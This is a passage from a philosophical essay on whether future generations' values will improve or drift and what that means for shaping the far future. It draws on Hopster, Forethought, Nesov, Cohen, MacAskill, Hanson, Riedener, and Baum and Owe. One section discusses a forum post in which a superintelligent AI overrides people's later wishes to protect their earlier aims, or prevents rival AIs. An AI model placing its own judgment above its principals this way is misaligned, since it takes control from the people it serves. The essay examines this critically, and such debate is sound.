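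The space also contains possibilities that nobody needs to worry about, such as a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. *Future value change* (Hopster 2022) excludes these by calling a possibility *realistic* if it fits what we know and also has some support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world may fit what we know, but nothing supports it. A society that no longer cares about chastity does have a precedent, because much of the Western world has largely stopped caring about it since the 1960s.

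Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too heavily on the goods that philosophers already list. Few people in 1950 would have listed sustainability, which became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. When the aim is to guide decisions, he recommends looking for realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, as climate scientists do when they can't estimate probabilities. This is sensible, but so far we have only our present values for judging whether a change in values is harmful.

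If Morris or Danaher is right, many changes in values are neither corrections nor drift. Foragers who shared their food and farmers who stored it could have been following different derivative principles, each right for its circumstances. Later people could abandon one of our rules without showing that we were wrong to follow it. But new conditions can also make a cruel rule profitable, as farming did with slavery, so a value isn't justified just because it suits a society's economy.

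Psychologists have found evidence that people underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers measured values by asking people how important ideals such as achievement and security were to them. People of a given age predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In another of the studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

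Comparing predicted with reported change may exaggerate people's mistake. Suppose a man is equally likely to rate achievement two points higher or two points lower in ten years. His best single forecast is no change, but he will later truthfully report a change of two points. A group of flawless forecasters could therefore appear to have the illusion. People may also misremember what they used to value. The concert prices are harder to explain by uncertainty about the direction of change, because a buyer who knows that her tastes might move in any direction should still pay less for the later ticket.

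In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people also expect others to come to share their views. Six studies covered politics, science and matters of taste. Both supporters and opponents of Donald Trump tended to think that people would move towards their side in the future. The effect was larger than people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them now, and it was strongest for views they regarded as objective. A field experiment with over 660,000 people showed that the belief can also affect political donations.

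The two sides can't both be right about where opinion is going, so at least one is forecasting badly. Moral realists should be especially careful, since they think their moral views are objective. None of these studies tested forecasts about distant centuries or other kinds of minds, but people would probably not forecast those any better. A prediction that the far future will share the predictor's values is mostly evidence about the predictor.

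### Would reflective people converge?

If people with different values tended to reach the same conclusions after careful reflection, that would be good evidence that the changes in their values were corrections. Forethought asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. It calls this outcome *WAM-convergence*, for widespread, accurate and motivational. The motivation has to be to do whatever is best, so someone who fights poverty but wouldn't change course on learning that something else mattered more doesn't have it.

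The essay argues that today's wide agreement on things like the value of health and wealth is weak evidence that people's values would converge. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. With far better technology, the first might turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and want almost nothing, which would appall the second. People also have reasons to conform, since those with strange moral views lose friends and trading partners. And people have hardly begun to reflect. More reflection could drive their views apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

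Even if moral realism is true, people's values might not converge. The moral truth might seem alien to most people, and they could learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because it would be inconvenient. If anti-realism is true, people would have to converge without any moral facts to guide them, starting from different intuitions and choosing different ways to reflect. Even two people who both ended up caring only about pleasure might disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of minds, were the most pleasant.

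The argument relies heavily on the assumption, from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the future's potential value. If many different futures were nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough, and people could plausibly reach it.

Even people who would converge might never get the chance. Humanity could die out, or competition could shape the future without anybody choosing it. False beliefs could spread because they are catchy, or an early decision could prevent later people from acting on what they learn.

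Optimists can reply that highly capable AI advisers would remove factual errors and bad reasoning, which cause much present disagreement. But people could do as politicians often do and ask their advisers only how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are right. Great wealth might help more, because once people have satisfied their selfish wants, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. Forethought accepts part of this but notes that billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of their income if they earn a 5% return.

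The essay argues that trade is more promising. If only a few people reached the right view, they could still bargain with everyone else. A minority who cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat them well, and a group with unusual ideals could take distant galaxies and leave the Milky Way to people who wanted something more familiar. Trade would fail if a handful of people held all the power and none of them had the right view. It could also make things worse, because someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless people who cared paid him. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%.

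Forethought also doubts the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. What humans have in common seems too vague to lead them all to one precise view. Anything strong enough to do so, such as a very good argument or something in the experience of pleasure itself, would probably work on other minds too. Humans might still roughly agree because they share so many human needs, but that agreement would not show that an intelligent bee who disagreed was wrong.

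## What value change implies for shaping the far future

If careful reflection would lead people to only partial agreement, as Forethought expects, nobody can rely on later generations to correct our values rather than drift away from them. People who can influence the far future might therefore try to ensure that later generations keep acting on present values. They might instead keep options open for later people who know more, or accept successors who care about other things.

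### Is a future with other values a loss?

Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues bluntly for securing present values. It responds to two people who were fairly relaxed about values changing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had said that human value has always evolved and will probably keep evolving along with technology. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that it would be "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

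Nesov compares this with how people often think about death. They believe they can't avoid dying, find the thought unbearable, and persuade themselves that death isn't real or is a good thing. But whether we can avoid something and whether it is bad are separate questions. If later agents have other values, they will shape the world to suit those values, and the result will be much worse by our values than it could have been. Nesov admits that we may be unable to prevent this but still calls it a loss.

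He adds that it makes no difference in the end whether the change is sudden or gradual. Suppose our values would give each century a score of 100 if people shaped the world by them, but only 20 if people shaped it by other values. Over a thousand centuries, a switch at the start would lose 80,000 points. If the score instead fell evenly from 100 to 20 over the first ten centuries, the loss would be 79,640. People would find the gradual change easier to get used to, but it would reduce the loss by less than half a per cent.

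One commenter objected that "optimised" has no meaning unless we specify which values to optimise for. A future shaped by new values is worse by the old values and better by the new ones. This is right, and it means that Nesov's argument gives the later people no reason to regret anything. But he claims only that the future would be worse by our values, which are the ones we act on. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life if her family would be tortured a minute after her death. People care about what happens after they die, and they judge it by the values they have now.

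It is less clear which values are "ours". A commenter distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from core values that all civilisations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Goertzel and Hanson may have meant only that values of the first kind will change, as they always have. Another commenter's present values include wanting people who have seen the future and thought about it to make its decisions. A third noted that our ancestors disapproved of lending at interest, but might have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy.

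If our values include this kind of openness, then by those values nothing is lost when later people change their minds for good reasons. Nesov's argument then applies only to drift. We still have a strong reason to prevent drift, but a method powerful enough to prevent it could easily prevent corrections too. For example, a government that had permanently fixed its values in 1700 would also have fixed its views about slavery.

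In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson wrote that we teach children values but are revolted by brainwashing that leaves them unable to question those values. He added that we are rightly wary of the worldwide control needed to stop every team from creating descendants without the approved values. He called this policy "value totalitarianism", though he thought it deserved consideration.

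### Valuing what already exists

People could also try to protect particular things instead of a whole set of values. G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his David and use the same rare material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen would keep the David, because exchanging it would mean valuing the sculpture only for the beauty it contains.

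Cohen thinks that a valuable thing can matter both as the particular thing it is and because of its relation to somebody, as an old wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it. Pugh and colleagues suspect that shared history explains most of this view's appeal. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve this morning and wanted to sacrifice it for something better this afternoon, few people would mind as much as they would mind losing it now. Cohen also allows that a good enough replacement can outweigh the bias towards keeping what exists, although we should still mourn the loss.

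He applied the idea to human nature too. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, even if they could eliminate envy, partly because those features help make humans the creatures we cherish.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses a similar conservatism to explain why we care about future generations. In lectures in 2015, he argued that we want humanity, music and science to continue because we already love humanity and value such things, even though we can't be attached to friends we haven't met or novels nobody has written in the way we are attached to existing ones. This allows for a great deal of change, since a person who loves music can hope that later composers will write something she has never imagined. Hilary Greaves objected in a review that much of this only describes what people already care about, whereas future people would matter even if nobody felt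 attached to anything.

Cohen's bias gives us a good reason to stop someone from destroying humanity to make room for better beings, but much less reason to control what distant people value. Hoel could use it to support his aim of keeping humanity human, but once a posthuman civilisation existed, its members could use the same argument against our replacing them.

### How much value would survival leave out?

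In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a reason to keep choices open. He divides the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

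MacAskill thinks the chance of survival is above 80% and that a surviving future will probably have less than 10% of the best feasible value. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as making survival certain, because 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

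If S is the chance of survival and F is the share of the best value that survivors can expect, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S).

This is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. It is 361 with a 95% chance of survival and 5% flourishing, and 9,801 with 99% and 1%. MacAskill admits that flourishing may be harder to improve than survival, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

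To use these figures, we have to rank very different futures on one scale. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, we must decide where an ordinary surviving future belongs, though it may contain beings quite unlike us. Suppose a woman thinks that long, happy lives for billions of people already achieve most of what matters, so she puts the ordinary future at 90. For her, perfect flourishing would add 0.8 × 10 = 8 points and certain survival would add 0.2 × 90 = 18. She should give priority to preventing extinction, even though she agrees with MacAskill about every probability. If Holm is right that we can't rank radically different lives, she has no good way to choose a number for the ordinary future.

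MacAskill says his argument doesn't depend on moral realism. But for an anti-realist, an estimate of what percentage of the best feasible value a future achieves describes only her own reflective preferences, so one person could truthfully say 10% and another 90% about the same future.

### Leaving room for better judgement

MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing ourselves to one vision now would be a great mistake. He recommends aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia the risk of extinction would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and societies would reflect carefully before making major decisions. Governments could move towards it by preventing a small group from taking all the power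 and by making some commitments explicitly temporary.

MacAskill's policy has much the same appeal as Blackford's advice to change people in small steps, and it is probably the best policy for anyone who thinks her present values may be mistaken. But it isn't neutral, because it secures a few present values so that later people can reconsider the rest. Someone who admired unquestioning obedience would see no point in protecting rival views or reflecting before major decisions.

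It also requires that later people be able to reconsider them. A 2026 online forum post starts from the assumption that engineers succeed in building superintelligent AI that reliably does what humans want. The AI would soon give people the technology to change what they want, and they would probably use it, perhaps at first to make themselves less cruel or prejudiced. The AI would then serve the new wishes, which could lead to further changes. The post compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever its own weathervane points.

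If people make themselves less anxious and, as a side effect, more impulsive, they then decide on the next modification more impulsively than their parents would have. As with Blackford's small steps, changes that people endorsed one by one could leave them with values that barely overlap with ours, and fashion might explain most of the changes. The post puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50%, which is a guess.

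One critic replied that people often confuse changing their basic aims with learning how to pursue them. The critic thinks changes in basic aims are nearly always bad, and that a well-designed AI would prevent them. Another reply was that a superintelligent AI would surely foresee the problem, and could at least cure some diseases, stop people from building another AI like it, and switch itself off.

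These replies show that the AI needn't follow people's latest wishes blindly. But if it protected their earlier aims against their later wishes, it would be securing old values instead of keeping choices open. The post asks whether we could protect just a few abstract features of human life that our descendants would always endorse. That would be a sensible compromise, but nobody has shown which features those are.

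### Accepting descendants unlike us

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that our descendants would probably have had very different values even without AI. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a century's worth of change would take two years, so some of us might live to meet these descendants and come into conflict with people more powerful than we are.

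Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, so a clear view of the next change might lead people to stop it, and then the one after that.

In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and Callard discuss a family that has run a grocery for ten generations and disowns its children for going into software. Most parents would tolerate more than this, but Hanson thinks nearly everyone has some limit. He also thinks our ancestors would find our attitudes to religion, community and war disgusting, and that we should expect to find our descendants' attitudes disgusting too.

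People accept the changes that produced them more readily than the changes that will replace them. He illustrates this with the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes a traveller apart and builds a copy elsewhere. When people imagine stepping into it, only about half think the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out, all of them think they were the person who went in.

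Callard replies that this makes sense, because we know more when we look back. She adds that ancient people couldn't have foreseen what they would gain by giving up small communities or the expectation that every man should fight in a war. The gains from future changes may be just as hard to foresee. Hanson agrees about the past, but points out that ancient people might not have seen our gains as gains, which weakens the historical case for accepting change.

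Hanson once asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. In *What Is Human Morals and Metamorals?*, Yudkowsky answers that we call evolution's path fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. He is surely right, and we are satisfied with past changes in values for the same reason.

Other critics doubt that AI is just another generation. A commenter on Hanson's essay says that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but fear superhuman AI because it could eliminate humans as humans have eliminated other species. In reply to Hanson's 2012 comment, someone pointed out that we could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child". So calling something a "descendant" does little to show that we should welcome it.

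A blog post, *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, favours moving a little towards Hanson's outlook because Yudkowsky's values are harder to satisfy. By itself this is a poor reason, just as conformity being easier to satisfy is a poor reason for Aneri to give up self-direction. The post's better reason is that people may mistake some of their wishes about descendants for basic values when those wishes only serve other aims.

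Hanson has a stronger argument about the danger of preventing change. He thinks the main alternative to competition is governance, and that only a very powerful world government could stop values from changing. Badly governed countries now lose ground to their rivals, but a world government would have none, so it might keep getting worse. Hanson acknowledges that competition could destroy much of what we value, perhaps even consciousness. He later became more worried about value change. In *Transcript of EP 235* of The Jim Rutt Show, he calls it shocking that a civilisation changes even its deepest values when people are so reluctant to rip out something like a phone system.

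### Caring less about distant people

We might also have less reason to care about the far future than many people think. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener argues that we should care less about people in the very distant future than about strangers alive today. He doesn't think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze for a thousand years tonight and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Even a small yearly discount would also have absurdly large effects. If each year's goods counted 99.99% as much as the previous year's, our interests would be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people in a million years.

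Riedener assumes instead that people's lives go well partly because they contain certain objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that the goods in lives in the far future will be radically unlike ours. Perhaps people will sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience.

Riedener compares caring about things like schmusic with the life of Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe in what she teaches. Leah's life is inauthentic because she arranges it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. To appreciate a value, we must respond to it in our thoughts and feelings because of what makes it valuable, and we can't do that for schmusic. If we cared as much about distant people as about our contemporaries, we would be more like Leah. Riedener also argues that helping such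 distant people adds less meaning to our lives than helping contemporaries does.

He still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. He opposes only the stronger view that long-term effects almost always decide what we ought to do. His argument is also more convincing about magnet concerts than about suffering, because we understand agony well enough to care about preventing it in any century. Even if helping distant people makes the helper's life less authentic, it is hard to believe that this loss could outweigh an enormous benefit to everyone else.

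### Preserving Earth and converting the rest

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposes a compromise between preserving what exists and replacing it with something better. People would keep Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and convert the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. For example, they might turn distant planets into giant minds with extremely happy experiences.

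Each side would give up little. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, and the universe contains at least as many galaxies. Even if we could reach only a billion similar galaxies, we could preserve the whole Milky Way and convert all but about a billionth of what we could reach. Life from Earth would lose the chance to spread further, but so far it has sent only five probes towards interstellar space.

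Someone who wants as much value as possible will ask why we shouldn't convert Earth too. Baum and Owe reject favouring humans merely because of their species, so they admit they have no definitive answer. Others think natural processes have value even on lifeless planets and would leave the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe find that less plausible, since hardly anyone would think turning Earth into another dead planet was an improvement.

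The proposal deals less well with changing values. Somebody has to decide what to create in the rest of the cosmos. If people decide now, they will impose present values on almost everything within reach, even if they preserve Earth. If they wait, people on Earth may change their minds about both parts of the agreement.

### What each position favours

None of the five positions implies a policy by itself. A universalist who expects later people's values to drift may want to secure more than a universalist who expects later people to learn, and a relativist may be too afraid of a world government to secure anything. The table shows which policy fits each position best.

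| Position | Policy it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Keep choices open, but secure the few principles that seem most certain | Later people may understand morality better than we do, though their approval wouldn't prove it |
| Framework relativism | Secure whatever matters most by one's own framework | Later people can't be closer to a single moral truth, so their disagreement isn't evidence of a mistake. Someone whose framework prizes self-government would keep choices open instead |
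| Relativism of distance | Accept other values, after passing on knowledge and habits of free inquiry | Williams thinks we shouldn't try to make distant generations share our values |
| Kind-relative value | Accept other values for other kinds of being, while preserving a place for humans | A good life for a posthuman may be worthless to a human, and the reverse. Agar would prefer that humans not become posthuman at all |
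| Scepticism about comparison | Keep choices open | If we can't rank thriving posthuman lives against thriving human ones, we have little basis for committing everyone to either. We can still try to prevent disease and unwanted suffering |
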